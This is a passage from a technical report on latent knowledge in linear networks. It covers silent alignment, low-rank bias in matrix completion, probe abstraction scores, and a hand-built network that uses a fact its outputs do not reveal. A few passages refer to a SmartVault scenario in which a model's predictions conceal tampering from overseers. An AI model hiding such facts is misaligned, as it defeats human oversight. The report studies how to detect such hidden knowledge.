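The equations used to prove silent alignment already contain the answer for the single-output case. Let q be half the NTK's strength along β, and r the component of the network's own map along β. While the outputs are small,

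dq/dt = 2sr

dr/dt = 2sq

Each quantity affects how fast the other changes. If r starts near zero, as it does when there are many random weights, then r/q = tanh(2st), which is already 0.96 at t = 1/s. The outputs therefore catch up with the kernel in about the time the kernel takes to align.

The hidden layer can even line up with β before the outputs do. For a network with 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, the same small-weight equations give an estimate of how well the hidden kernel and the outputs each line up with β, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The comparison uses the table of products between the outputs for every pair of inputs, which can be measured in the same way as the hidden kernel.

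| Time | Outputs | Hidden kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1/s | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| 2/s | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The hidden kernel lags because W₁ still contains its initial random weights in all the other directions, while the outputs contain much less of this randomness. A probe would have to find β among those random weights, but magnifying the outputs would show it more clearly.

For balanced weights there is a more general argument. Balance persists throughout training, so at every moment, and not only at the end,

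(W₁ᵀW₁)² = (W₂W₁)ᵀ(W₂W₁)

The right-hand side contains only the end-to-end map, which can be fully recovered from the outputs. Its matrix square root therefore gives the hidden kernel, including any grouping the kernel contains. Small random weights satisfy the equation well only once they have grown. But anything in the hidden kernel at the start that is missing from the outputs comes from the random initialization, so it does not meet the requirement that training put it there.

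Silent alignment therefore passes the unreported test only if the questioner sees rounded outputs instead of exact ones. At 0.5τ all 28 outputs in the running example round to 0.0 at one decimal place, while the probe on the hidden layer gives the salmon 0.35. But with the same rounding, a plain regression would pass too. A one-matrix network that starts at zero has an exact scaled-down copy of the table in its weights as soon as training begins, and at 0.04τ all its outputs also round to 0.0. In both cases the rounding hides the knowledge, whether or not there is a hidden layer. The SmartVault's tampering is different because the predicted video would still show a diamond if it were read to any number of decimal places.

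## Low-rank bias and facts the network was never shown

When the training data include every entry of a table, as they do for the living things, fully trained networks of any depth have the same outputs. If some entries are missing, many end-to-end maps fit the data, and networks of different depths can converge to different ones. Depth can then change what a network predicts, as well as how its hidden layer is organized.

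Matrix completion is the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix. For example, a film service may have a few ratings from each customer and want to predict the rest. A linear network can attempt this by taking a one-hot input for each column, giving one output for each row, and computing the loss only on the known entries. The missing entries are predictable only if the full matrix has some regularity, and researchers usually assume that it has low rank.

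The table of living things is a poor example, because its rows for flying, swimming, bark and petals already give it the maximum rank of four, whatever the other rows contain. A two-by-two table works better:

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Property 2 | 2 | ? |

If this table has rank one, item B's column is a multiple of item A's. B has twice as much of property 1 as A, so the missing entry is 4.

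A one-matrix network has a separate weight for each entry. The missing entry doesn't affect the loss, so its weight has zero gradient and stays at its initial value. In a two-matrix network, the same output depends on the weights from item B to the hidden units and on the weights from the hidden units to property 2. Training changes both sets, because B's property 1 and A's property 2 are in the data. With a single hidden unit, fitting the three known entries forces the missing one to be 2 × 2 / 1 = 4. With two or more hidden units, the network could fit the known entries and predict any number for the missing one. Gradient descent from small weights still tends towards 4, because it learns one mode at a time and one mode is enough to fit the known entries.

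### When the prediction reaches 4

The known entries have to be connected for the network to find a lowest-rank solution. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, call a set of entries connected if a path leads from any one to any other through shared rows or columns. They trained two-matrix networks from very small random weights on every pattern of known entries in a three-by-three matrix. The networks found a lowest-rank solution whenever the pattern was connected, but not when it was disconnected. The three known entries above are connected because the 1 shares a row with one of the 2s and a column with the other.

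How small the starting weights must be depends on the determinant of the end-to-end map. Razin and Cohen (2020) prove in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* that gradient flow never changes the determinant's sign if the weights are balanced. Once the network fits the known entries, its determinant is the prediction minus 4. The prediction therefore ends at 4 or above if the determinant starts positive, and at 4 or below if it starts negative. Common random starts are equally likely to have either sign.

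As the initialization shrinks, the final prediction approaches 4 much faster when the determinant is positive than when it is negative. Suppose both singular values of each matrix start at α. When the determinant is positive, an estimate from the gradient-flow equations puts the final prediction within a thousandth of 4 at α = 0.1. When it is negative, the unwanted second mode grows while the first is settling, and the prediction ends at roughly 3.7 for α = 0.0001 and 3.99 for α = 0.000001, though the exact figures depend on how the starting weights line up with the data. A "small" initialization may therefore have to be far smaller than anyone uses in practice.

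### Low norm or low rank

The first explanation for this behavior involved the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) noticed in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* that gradient descent on two factors tended to find solutions with a low nuclear norm. They conjectured that with small enough steps and starting weights, it would find the one with the lowest nuclear norm.

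In the two-by-two example, that conjecture gives the wrong answer. Filling in the missing entry with 1 gives singular values of 3 and 1, which sum to 4, while filling it in with 4 gives 5 and 0, which sum to 5. Minimizing the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, would therefore fill in 1 rather than 4.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) compared the minimum-nuclear-norm solution with the solutions found by linear networks on 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. With many known entries, the minimum-nuclear-norm solution and networks of every depth all recovered the matrix. With few known entries, the networks found solutions with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, which is a smooth count of the significant singular values. Networks with three or four matrices recovered the missing entries much more accurately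 than networks with two.

They traced the effect of depth to how fast each mode grows. For N balanced matrices, a mode of strength σ in the end-to-end map obeys

dσ/dt = N σ^(2 − 2/N) g

where g measures how much the loss would fall if that mode grew. With one matrix, the size of the mode makes no difference. With more, large modes grow faster than small ones:

| Matrices | Growth depends on | Speed of a mode at 1 relative to a mode at 0.01, for equal g |
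|---|---|---|
| 1 | g alone | 1 |
| 2 | σ | 100 |
| 3 | σ^(4/3) | 464 |
| 4 | σ^(3/2) | 1,000 |

The largest mode can therefore fit much of the data before the others have grown, which removes the error that would have made them grow. The argument that depth widens the gap between modes assumes that the singular directions have stopped moving, so it does not cover early training.

Razin and Cohen then found a case where no norm could explain the outcome. They changed the known corner of the two-by-two table to 0 and the two entries beside it to 1. No finite value for the missing entry gives this table rank one, but the second singular value shrinks towards zero as the missing entry grows without limit. If the determinant is positive at the start of training, reducing the loss to zero drives the missing entry and every norm to infinity, at any depth of two or more. The original example is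 a milder version of the same problem, since its rank-one answer would be 400 if the known corner were 0.01 instead of 1.

For networks with two matrices, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) show in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* that, under some assumptions, gradient flow from infinitesimal initial weights is equivalent to an algorithm that raises the rank only when necessary. Bai and colleagues show that this equivalence fails when the known entries are disconnected. Theory for deeper networks is less complete. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey, reports that theory can't yet fully explain how often networks with two, three and four matrices recover a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 2.

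### Weight decay can choose a different answer

Weight decay makes the preference explicit. Wang and Jacot (2024), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, use the fact that the smallest sum of squared weights with which L matrices can represent a given map is

L × Σ sᵢ^(2/L)

where the s's are the map's singular values. With two matrices this is twice the nuclear norm. As L grows, each term gets closer to 1 for any nonzero singular value, so the sum comes closer to counting modes. For the running example the cost is:

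| Matrices | Missing entry 1 | Missing entry 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 8.9 |

A two-matrix network trained to convergence with very weak weight decay therefore predicts about 1, while the same network trained from tiny initial weights without decay predicts about 4. With three matrices, the best solution under weak decay again predicts 4.

Training may not find that solution, because weight decay gives networks with three or more matrices several local minima of different rank. Wang and Jacot prove that stochastic gradient descent can jump from a higher-rank region to a lower-rank one but can't jump back. In one run on a two-by-two completion problem, a three-matrix network became rank one after about 2,000 steps. They copied the network at various times and trained the copies further with weaker decay. Only the copies made after the jump got the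 missing entry right. However, the wait for a jump can be extremely long, and training indefinitely can push the rank below that of the true matrix.

Low rank in the hidden layer is a separate matter from low rank in the predictions. Varre, Vladarean and colleagues (2023), in *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, study regressions with fewer examples than input dimensions, where each example comes with all its outputs. They start W₂ at zero and give every singular value of W₁ the size √(2γ). The end-to-end map that training reaches is the same for every γ, but the hidden layer is not. A mode of strength σ in that map gives W₁ a singular value of

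√(√(σ² + γ²) + γ)

and all the other singular values stay at √(2γ). If the map has one mode of strength 5, then γ = 0.01 gives one singular value of 2.24 and the rest 0.14, while γ = 10 gives 4.60 and 4.47. Only the first of these layers is close to rank one, yet the two networks make the same predictions. In these regressions, an input direction that never occurs in training has an output of zero, so the low-rank layer infers nothing about it. The two-by-two network can infer something about item B because it has already seen one of B's properties.

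### Three matrices do what two cannot

Connectivity matters so much in a two-matrix network because each row of W₂ affects only one property and each column of W₁ affects only one item. Suppose a table has two known entries, both equal to 1, on the diagonal. They share neither a row nor a column, so training on one doesn't affect the weights that produce the other. In a three-matrix network, both entries depend on the entire middle matrix.

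Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, call training coupled when the known entries can't be split into groups that never affect one another's weights in this way. With three or more matrices, random starting weights almost always give coupled training, whichever entries are known. To get exact solutions, Shin and Yun consider known entries that are all equal and form blocks along the diagonal, and start every matrix with α on its diagonal and α/m everywhere else. For the two-by-two case with m = 10, their formulas give:

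| Matrices | α | Singular values after training | Both missing entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any | 1.20 and 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.955 and 0.045 | 0.955 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.9999 and 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

The growth equation shows why. The two known entries always have the same error, so g is the same for both modes. With two matrices, both modes grow by the same factor, so they keep their initial ratio of about 1.5 to 1 however small the weights are. With three matrices, growth is proportional to σ^(4/3), so the larger mode increasingly outgrows the smaller one. Shin and Yun prove that for any depth of three or more and any finite m above 1, the result approaches rank one as α shrinks. This settled a problem that had been open even when both known entries equal 1.

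Their proof covers only this family of starting weights. If the off-diagonal weights start at exactly zero, training is decoupled at every depth and the missing entries stay at zero. But in their experiments, networks with random Gaussian starting weights, or with unequal or noisy diagonal entries, behaved much as the theory predicts. They also found that deeper versions of two standard image classifiers had lower average effective rank. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes low-rank structure as common in trained nonlinear networks, though nearly all the theory of how it emerges concerns linear ones.

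Rank one doesn't determine the missing entries in this example, because any nonzero number c in one gap and 1/c in the other gives a rank-one table. The network predicts 1 for both because its off-diagonal weights started out positive and equal. Reversing the starting signs of those weights in every matrix would change both predictions to −1, while the two known entries would stay the same throughout training.

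### Earlier training can block the inference

A network trained first on a few entries may fail to find the low-rank solution when more become available. This is a form of plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to adapt to new data. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reported it in matrix completion, and Shin and Yun later explained how it arises with two matrices.

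Their theorem applies to the running example with its columns exchanged, so that the two 2s lie on the diagonal. Suppose a two-matrix network is trained on only the 2s, with both matrices starting at a multiple of the identity. Each matrix becomes √2 times the identity, and the end-to-end map has two modes of strength 2. If the 1 is then added to the training data and training continues, the theorem shows that the prediction for the missing entry becomes negative, even though the three known entries are connected and a value of 4 would make the matrix rank one. Solving the equations approximately gives about −0.01. A network trained on all three entries from the beginning, starting from small enough weights, would have predicted a number close to 4.

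The weights are already large after the first phase, so a slight adjustment fits the new entry. This eliminates the error before training can remove the second mode.

Shin and Yun also tested this on a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5, training on 2,000 entries and then adding 1,000 more. Networks with two matrices ended with higher rank and larger errors than networks trained on all 3,000 entries from scratch. Deeper networks had mostly found low-rank solutions in the first phase, so the gap was much smaller for them. The 2023 paper had reported the opposite effect of depth. It stopped training after a fixed number of steps, whereas Shin and Yun trained until the loss fell below a threshold, so slow learning in deep networks may explain some of the disagreement.

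### Adam loses much of the bias

The low-rank bias also depends on the optimizer. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026), this scaling removes much of the low-rank bias that gradient descent shows from the same small initialization.

Singh's explanation starts from the symmetry that lets the hidden units be rotated without changing the end-to-end map. The gradients rotate with the units, so gradient descent from a rotated start produces the same predictions at every step. Adam's steps don't rotate with the units. If a hidden layer has two units and the gradient for their weights is (3, 4), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), because it divides each component by its own size. If the units are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the step is proportional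 to (1, 0), which has a different length and a different direction relative to the gradient. Adam can therefore train the two networks to different final predictions, even though they started with identical outputs and the choice of axes has no effect on the loss.

Singh tested nine optimizers on recovering a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3. The data were 462 random weighted sums of the matrix's 1,600 entries. That is twice the matrix's 231 degrees of freedom, but few enough that many higher-rank matrices also fit. At their best learning rates, gradient descent and the three other methods that respect rotational symmetry all had average errors below 0.3, measured relative to the size of the true matrix. The five methods that rescale weights individually all did worse. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 across a 100-fold range of learning rates.

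To separate the possible causes, Singh modified how Adam shares its scaling among weights:

| Scaling | Error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for every weight (Adam) | 0.570 | 14.5 |
| Shared across the hidden units in each row | 0.461 | 9.0 |
| Shared by all weights | 0.201 | 5.4 |

Sharing across hidden units restores the rotation symmetry but closes only about 30% of the gap in error. Singh attributes the rest to the step sizes, which still differ between rows and speed up weak directions, reducing the head start of the strong ones. Symmetry isn't sufficient for recovery, since another method that preserved it had an error of 0.61.

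This is compatible with Shin and Yun's finding that depth lowered rank under Adam as well. They compared deep networks with shallow ones under the same optimizer, while Singh compared optimizers on two matrices. Adam can weaken the low-rank bias at a given depth and still leave deeper networks with a stronger bias than shallow ones.

### An answer nobody has asked for

After training from suitably small weights, the network has a definite answer for item B's property 2, although the training data did not include one. A lookup table built from the same data would have no answer. Depth has therefore added content, and the five tests can show whether that content is latent.

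The missing entry passes the information test because changing the known corner in the training data from 1 to 2 would change the prediction from 4 to 2. It passes the access test because the second matrix computes the answer linearly from B's hidden activity. It also passes the use test, because the mode that produces the 4 also fits the three known entries. But it passes less directly than Christiano and colleagues would want, since an error in the missing entry would never raise the loss.

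Training determines the answer in some cases but not in others. In the running example, gradient descent from almost any small, balanced starting weights leads to 4. When only the diagonal is known, a sign change in the starting weights changes the prediction from 1 to −1. That prediction therefore fails the test, even though the network reliably finds a rank-one solution.

The inferred entry fails the unreported test in every case, because presenting item B and reading the second output gives the answer immediately. A calculator gives 156 for 13 × 12 the first time anyone enters it, and nobody would say that the number had been hidden until then. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, the entry might be latent for an observer who could see only the other three outputs, but allowing that observer one more query would remove the restriction. No extra query of that kind would expose the tampering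 in the SmartVault.

It is also doubtful that every inferred entry counts as knowledge. The network's prediction of 4 is correct only if the real table has rank one, and it would still predict 4 if the true value were 7. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found the same problem in language models. They taught five models facts about invented people. The training data gave one fact, such as a city of residence, for everyone, but gave an associated fact, such as a language, for only a fifth of them. The models then inferred that other residents of Paris spoke French. When the training data paired countries with programming languages instead, the models often extended that association too, though generally less accurately.

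Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer with linear attention. The model made the inference when two of its weight matrices were separate, but not when a single matrix replaced their product, although both versions could represent the same functions. As in the two-by-two table, the factored model inferred the missing fact whether or not the pattern behind it was real.

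A model without hidden layers can also make such inferences. Wang and Jacot prove that the local minima of a deep linear network with weight decay represent the same maps as the local minima of a single matrix with the corresponding penalty on its singular values. A regression with the three-matrix penalty and no hidden layer would therefore also favor 4 for the missing entry.

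## Depth and the directions a linear probe can find

Depth can also change how the hidden layers arrange what a network has learned. If the layers represent "animal" along the same direction for every item, someone who can label only a few items can find that direction and use it to classify the others.

Many methods for reading and steering language models rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same list as subtracting "woman" from "man", which suggests that both differences represent gender. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. Counterexamples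 have refuted the strong version. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute, because showing that one feature is not a direction does not rule out that others are.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that a feature is represented linearly can be tested only once it specifies a model, a layer, a dataset and a definition of the feature. The result can depend on the definition. In a model trained on Othello games, linear probes that classified pieces as black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. They also point out that the main proofs that language models represent features linearly cover only the last layer. For a linear network, mathematical analysis can cover every layer and all of training.

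### One concept in two contexts

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study data with four kinds of item: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Subtracting the average hidden activity of red circles from that of red squares gives the shape direction in red, u_red. The blue items give u_blue in the same way. The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

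α = u_red · u_blue / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖)

The score is 1 if the directions are parallel, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Formal versions of the linear representation hypothesis require a score of exactly 1 for a two-valued concept.

The score matters to anyone who trains a probe in one context and uses it in another. A probe that learns shape from red items alone, by comparing the two averages, points along u_red. If the blue items' scores on this probe are roughly normally distributed, its error rate on them is about

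Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ)

where σ is the spread of the blue items of one shape along the probe, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose ‖u_blue‖/2σ is 2. The probe then makes 2% errors at a score of 1, 10% at 0.63, 25% at 0.33 and 50% at 0. More red examples would not help, since they only measure u_red more precisely. (The formula also assumes that the threshold sits midway between blue squares and blue circles, and finding that midpoint takes some blue examples, though not necessarily labeled ones.) A reporter trained on scenarios that people can check faces the same difficulty in scenarios that they can't.

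The table of living things fits this design if kingdom replaces shape, with the canary and the oak as one context and the salmon and the rose as the other. The two-label probe's score for the salmon then equals the abstraction score for kingdom, which is 0 for the raw inputs, 0.27 for the hidden layer of the minimum-weight-norm network and 0.50 for the outputs.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that architecture alone explains why concepts have consistent directions. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pass information through linear steps, including the final readout. If such a step recovers a feature in every context, a single direction must give the feature's value in all of them. This is true, but it guarantees only that a good probe exists. The abstraction score measures whether labels from one context are enough to find that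 probe. In the names network, a single direction separates the kingdoms perfectly, but the abstraction score is 0 because the canary-oak difference is at right angles to the salmon-rose difference.

Saurez and colleagues also show that changing the readout can change the hidden layer. They trained a transformer with a nonlinear readout on division modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. The linear probe also succeeded in some runs where the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle. These results support their view that linear readouts constrain representations, but they don't show how closely the directions in different contexts will align.

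### Where the score ends up

Yang and colleagues make two main assumptions to solve for the score during training. The first is that the readout, the network's last matrix, is always at its optimum for the current hidden layer, as if it learned much faster than the other weights. A penalty of ‖W_r‖²/2γ on the readout weights W_r keeps that optimum finite. The second is that the data are symmetric. Swapping squares and circles everywhere, or red and blue, must not change the inner products between inputs, between targets, or between initial hidden activities.

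Under this symmetry, shape, color and their interaction are separate modes. The interaction is positive for red squares and blue circles and negative for the other two kinds, so it is the part that makes the shape direction depend on color. Let ν be the interaction's strength in a kernel divided by the strength of shape. Then

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

Yang and colleagues treat shape as the signal and the interaction as noise, which makes ν a noise-to-signal ratio. With L hidden layers that share the change in each mode equally, the ratio in the last hidden layer ends at

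ν_L = ν_x^(1/(L+1)) ν_y^(L/(L+1))

where ν_x is the ratio in the inputs and ν_y the ratio in the targets. If these are 0.5 and 0.1, the scores are:

| Where the score is measured | Ratio ν | Abstraction score |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.500 | 0.33 |
| Last hidden layer, L = 1 | 0.224 | 0.63 |
| Last hidden layer, L = 2 | 0.171 | 0.71 |
| Last hidden layer, L = 3 | 0.150 | 0.74 |
| Last hidden layer, L = 8 | 0.120 | 0.79 |
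| Targets, the limit for large L | 0.100 | 0.82 |

The law also holds without the fast readout. In a balanced network that fits symmetric data exactly, each of the L + 1 matrices changes a given mode's strength by the same factor, so the ratio also changes by the same factor at every step. With eight hidden layers, multiplying the ratio by 0.836 at each of nine steps takes it from 0.5 to 0.1. The score is 0.41 in the first hidden layer, 0.61 in the fourth and 0.79 in the eighth. For the living things, the law gives 0.27 with one hidden layer, as before, and 0.45 in the last of eight.

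Adding depth moves the last hidden layer toward the geometry of the targets, but never past it. Whether this raises the score depends on the data. If the ratio were 0.1 for the inputs and 0.5 for the targets, a network with one hidden layer would still end with a score of 0.63, but one with eight would end with 0.41. If the targets contain no interaction, as when they are separate labels for shape and color, the final score is 1 at any depth. In every case the hidden layers lie between the inputs and the targets, so at the end of training none has a more consistent shape direction than both the inputs and the outputs.

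### Passing the final value

Like the salmon's score during training, the abstraction score can be much higher partway through than at the end. With one hidden layer, the strength λ of a mode in the hidden kernel obeys

dλ/dt = 2γxyλ / (1 + γλ)²

where x and y are the mode's strengths in the inputs and targets. While λ is small, the mode grows exponentially at a rate proportional to xy. In the example, shape's rate is 20 times the interaction's, so the noise-to-signal ratio collapses and the score approaches 1. Once the readout can use shape well, the denominator slows its growth. The interaction then catches up until the ratio reaches its final value, √(ν_xν_y).

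Yang and colleagues prove that the score overshoots in this way whenever it starts below its final value and ν_xν_y is between 0 and 1. Smaller starting weights bring the peak closer to 1. The time the score spends near 1 grows in proportion to the logarithm of the inverse starting scale, so it has no upper limit.

Solving the equation for the example shows how long this can last. The starting scale is the initial value of γλ for shape, the hidden layer starts with the inputs' ratio of 0.5, and time is in units of 1/(2γxy) for shape. With a starting scale of 0.001, the score passes 0.98 at about time 4 and stays above it until about time 116. With a starting scale of 0.0001, it stays above 0.98 until about time 168. A researcher who stopped training at time 100 would find an almost perfectly consistent shape direction and could easily mistake it for the final result.

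The paper's readout formula shows what the outputs contain in the meantime. The optimal readout passes on a fraction γλ/(1 + γλ) of each mode in the targets. Shape is stronger than the interaction in the hidden layer, so the readout passes on a larger fraction of it. The outputs are therefore always at least as clean as the targets, and in the example, with a starting scale of 0.001, they are cleaner than the hidden layer too:

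| Time | Score in the hidden layer | Score in the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.98 | Above 0.999 |
| 21 (peak) | 0.999 | Above 0.999 |
| 116 | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| End of training | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The score of 0.95 at time 0 depends on assuming an optimal readout, which fits the targets before the hidden layer has learned anything. When Yang and colleagues ran simulations in which both matrices learned at the same rate, the scores were different early in training but similar later. They caution that the assumption does not describe the earliest phase accurately.

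With these ratios, the hidden layer becomes cleaner than the outputs only if the starting scale is below about 10⁻¹⁷, and then only for part of the decline. By then the readout is amplifying a faint interaction because fitting the targets requires it. At the peak, when the hidden layer's shape direction is most consistent, the outputs are still cleaner, so the hidden layer fails the unreported test.

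### Hidden layers that stay close to the inputs

Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, find that the targets leave a much fainter mark on the hidden layers. They don't follow training from a particular start. Instead they average over all the weights that fit the training data, giving smaller weights more probability. Their theory is exact for large networks in which the number of examples, P, stays proportional to the number of units per layer, N. For a network with one output and N larger than P, the average kernel of hidden layer l is

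cₗK₀ + (mₗ/N)yyᵀ

Here K₀ is the input kernel, y is the list of correct outputs, and cₗ and mₗ are numbers that depend on the layer. In a wide network the second term changes each entry only slightly, so the table of similarities looks much like the table for the inputs.

The small changes can still add up. If the correct outputs are all 1 or −1, every entry of yyᵀ/N contributes in the same direction along the pattern y, giving a total strength of P/N. This is 0.5 when there are half as many examples as units, at any network size. A probe trained on a few labels to predict that output could therefore benefit from a change that is hard to see in any single entry.

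The task's share also grows with depth. In layer l, the ratio of the task term's coefficient to the input term's is proportional to 1 + r + ... + r^(l−1), where r depends on the data and on how strongly the average favors small weights. If r is 2, the ratios in the first three layers are proportional to 1, 3 and 7. Deeper layers resemble the targets more in both theories, but the theories differ in how far the layers move. Li and Sompolinsky had to favor small weights strongly to make the task's contribution easy to see.

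In one of their simulations, a linear network with three hidden layers learned to recognize four handwritten digits and to sort them into two groups. The task's contribution to the kernel grew from layer to layer. The differences between individual digits within that contribution were most pronounced in the first hidden layer and faded in later layers relative to the difference between the groups. In another simulation, the targets clearly contained two distinctions, but one depended on an input direction with a tenth of the usual variance and was almost absent from the task's contribution to the hidden kernel. The final-score law also reflects this influence of the inputs, since with one hidden layer a mode's final strength depends equally on its strengths in the inputs and the targets.

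### What a nonlinearity does to the score

In a nonlinear network, a hidden unit computes a weighted sum and then transforms it. Yang and colleagues prove an attenuation law for very wide layers with symmetric data, under which the transformation multiplies the abstraction score by a factor between 0 and 1. The proof covers ReLU, its leaky variants and the S-shaped function erf.

The loss can be large. Suppose the four kinds of item sit at the corners of a square centered on zero, so that the score before the transformation is 1. If the kernel is scaled so that each kind has an inner product of 1 with itself, neighboring corners have an inner product of 0 and opposite corners have −1. ReLU removes the negative sums, which raises the inner products to 0.32 for neighboring corners and 0 for opposite corners after rescaling. The score falls to 0.32/(1 − 0.32), or about 0.47.

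This law compares one layer before and after its nonlinearity at a single point in training. It doesn't imply that nonlinear networks always finish training with lower scores than linear ones, because the weights can adapt to the nonlinearity.

Yang and colleagues tested the predictions of the linear-network theory on small ResNets, image classifiers in which each block adds its output to its input. The images showed red and blue cubes and spheres against varying backgrounds. As the theory predicts, smaller starting weights gave higher peak scores, and deeper networks finished with higher scores in their last layer. In networks with eight blocks, the score also rose from block to block.

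They found a similar order in recordings from macaque monkeys, where the later of two visual areas scored much higher on whether an object was natural and whether it had limbs. In the earlier area, probes trained in one context and tested in another were right less than 40% of the time. That is worse than guessing, so the learned direction tended to point the wrong way in the new context. These results agree with the predicted order of the layers but don't test the formula's exact values.

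Researchers tested the attenuation law in large models by replacing the nonlinearity in a single block with a linear function and measuring the activations just after that block. In DINOv3, an image model with 24 blocks, this raised or preserved the shape score at every block. In Gemma 4 E2B, a language model from Google, they studied 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs for each. The score rose for all 18 directions, and the average rose from 0.207 to 0.242. Probes trained on half of the pairs and tested on the other half did at least as well as before in 17 of the 18 cases, and their average accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%.

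The gain in accuracy is tiny, averaging less than one word per direction. Each test used 80 words, so one word is worth 1.25 percentage points. The only decline, for French to Spanish, was one word. The rise in the abstraction score is better evidence because it occurred every time, although 15 of the 18 directions involve English and are not independent trials.

The probe reaches about 94% accuracy despite a score near 0.2 because it learned from 40 word pairs instead of one. If the differences between paired words have equal length and an average cosine of 0.207 with one another, the mean of 40 of them has a cosine of about 0.43 with a new one, because averaging removes much of what is specific to each pair. A probe trained on many contexts can therefore work well even where one trained on a single context would transfer poorly.

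## A network that holds and uses a fact it does not report

In a balanced two-matrix network with one-hot inputs, the exact outputs determine the hidden kernel, including any grouping in it. A grouping can therefore be hidden from the outputs only if the two matrices are unbalanced.

The simplest way to get a network that uses a fact without reporting it is to build one by hand. The following example was made up for this report to give a linear network its best chance of having latent knowledge.

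### Silencing two outputs

We take the two-matrix network that has learned the full table of living things from small weights and set the two rows of W₂ that produce "moves" and "has roots" to zero, leaving W₁ unchanged. Braun and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that changes like this, made downstream of a hidden layer, can entirely change a network's function without altering the layer itself.

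The five remaining outputs are still correct. Every item grows, and each has one property of its own. Any two different items now share exactly one property, so the outputs no longer pair the canary with the salmon. As before, the last column gives the salmon's score on a minimum-norm probe with two labels, +1 for the canary and −1 for the oak:

| Where the probe reads | Inner product, same item | Same kingdom | Different kingdoms | Salmon's score |
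|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer | 1.59 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Five remaining outputs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The grouping disappears between the hidden layer and the outputs because what remains of W₂ after the cut exactly undoes it. W₁ multiplies the animal-plant pattern by 1.32 and the canary-salmon and oak-rose contrasts by 1. Before the cut, W₂ multiplied the animal-plant pattern by another 1.32. After the cut, W₂ multiplies that pattern by only 0.76. Since 1.32 × 0.76 is 1 after rounding, all three contrasts reach the outputs with equal strength.

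### Running the five tests

The fact that might be latent is that the canary belongs with the salmon, and the oak with the rose. The network's weights hold this fact whatever the input. "This input is an animal" is a different fact, and anyone who knows that only animals fly or swim can still read it from the outputs. The outputs for flying and swimming add up to 1 for animals and 0 for plants.

Suppose three training tables are equally likely. The canary shares "moves" with the salmon in one, the oak in another, and the rose in the third, and in each table the other two items share "has roots". The remaining five rows are the same in all three tables. After the cut, the three trained networks therefore give identical outputs for every input, but their hidden kernels differ. In Yetman's terms, the pairing has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, all of which the hidden layer carries.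 The outputs carry none of this information, so no calculation on them could identify the pairing better than chance. The pairing passes both the information test and the unreported test.

It passes the access test because a linear probe needs only two labels to group the salmon with the canary and the rose with the oak.

The use test deletes the animal-plant component from the hidden activity. The canary's output for flying then falls from 1 to 0.75, its output for swimming falls to −0.25, and its outputs for bark and petals rise to 0.25. The squared error over all four items rises from 0 to 1. A smaller edit keeps the component but reduces its stretch from 1.32 to 1, which removes only the grouping. This raises the error to about 0.06, because the second matrix depends on the extra stretch.

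The network passes this test only weakly, because deleting the "canary or oak" contrast also raises the error by 1. The names network, with the same two rows cut, has the same five outputs without grouping any items. The outputs require a hidden layer that distinguishes the four items, but they don't depend on which items are alike.

The grouping also passes the last test. Retraining from other small random weights would produce the same hidden kernel, and training on one of the other two tables would produce a different pairing. The cut was arbitrary, but it only deleted weights, so it can't have created the grouping.

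None of the earlier candidates passed all five tests, because exact outputs or one more query revealed the fact each one held. This network has only four possible one-hot inputs, and even the exact outputs for all four don't determine the pairing.

A report needs an exact definition because it can contain more than its main answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether an object was in a picture. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly reflected things that affected the answer, such as image noise. Scores for a larger set of words also revealed properties of the object that the question had not mentioned, such as its material. Someone who looked only at the answer might wrongly conclude that the model's output contained no information about those properties.

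### How further training can erase the grouping

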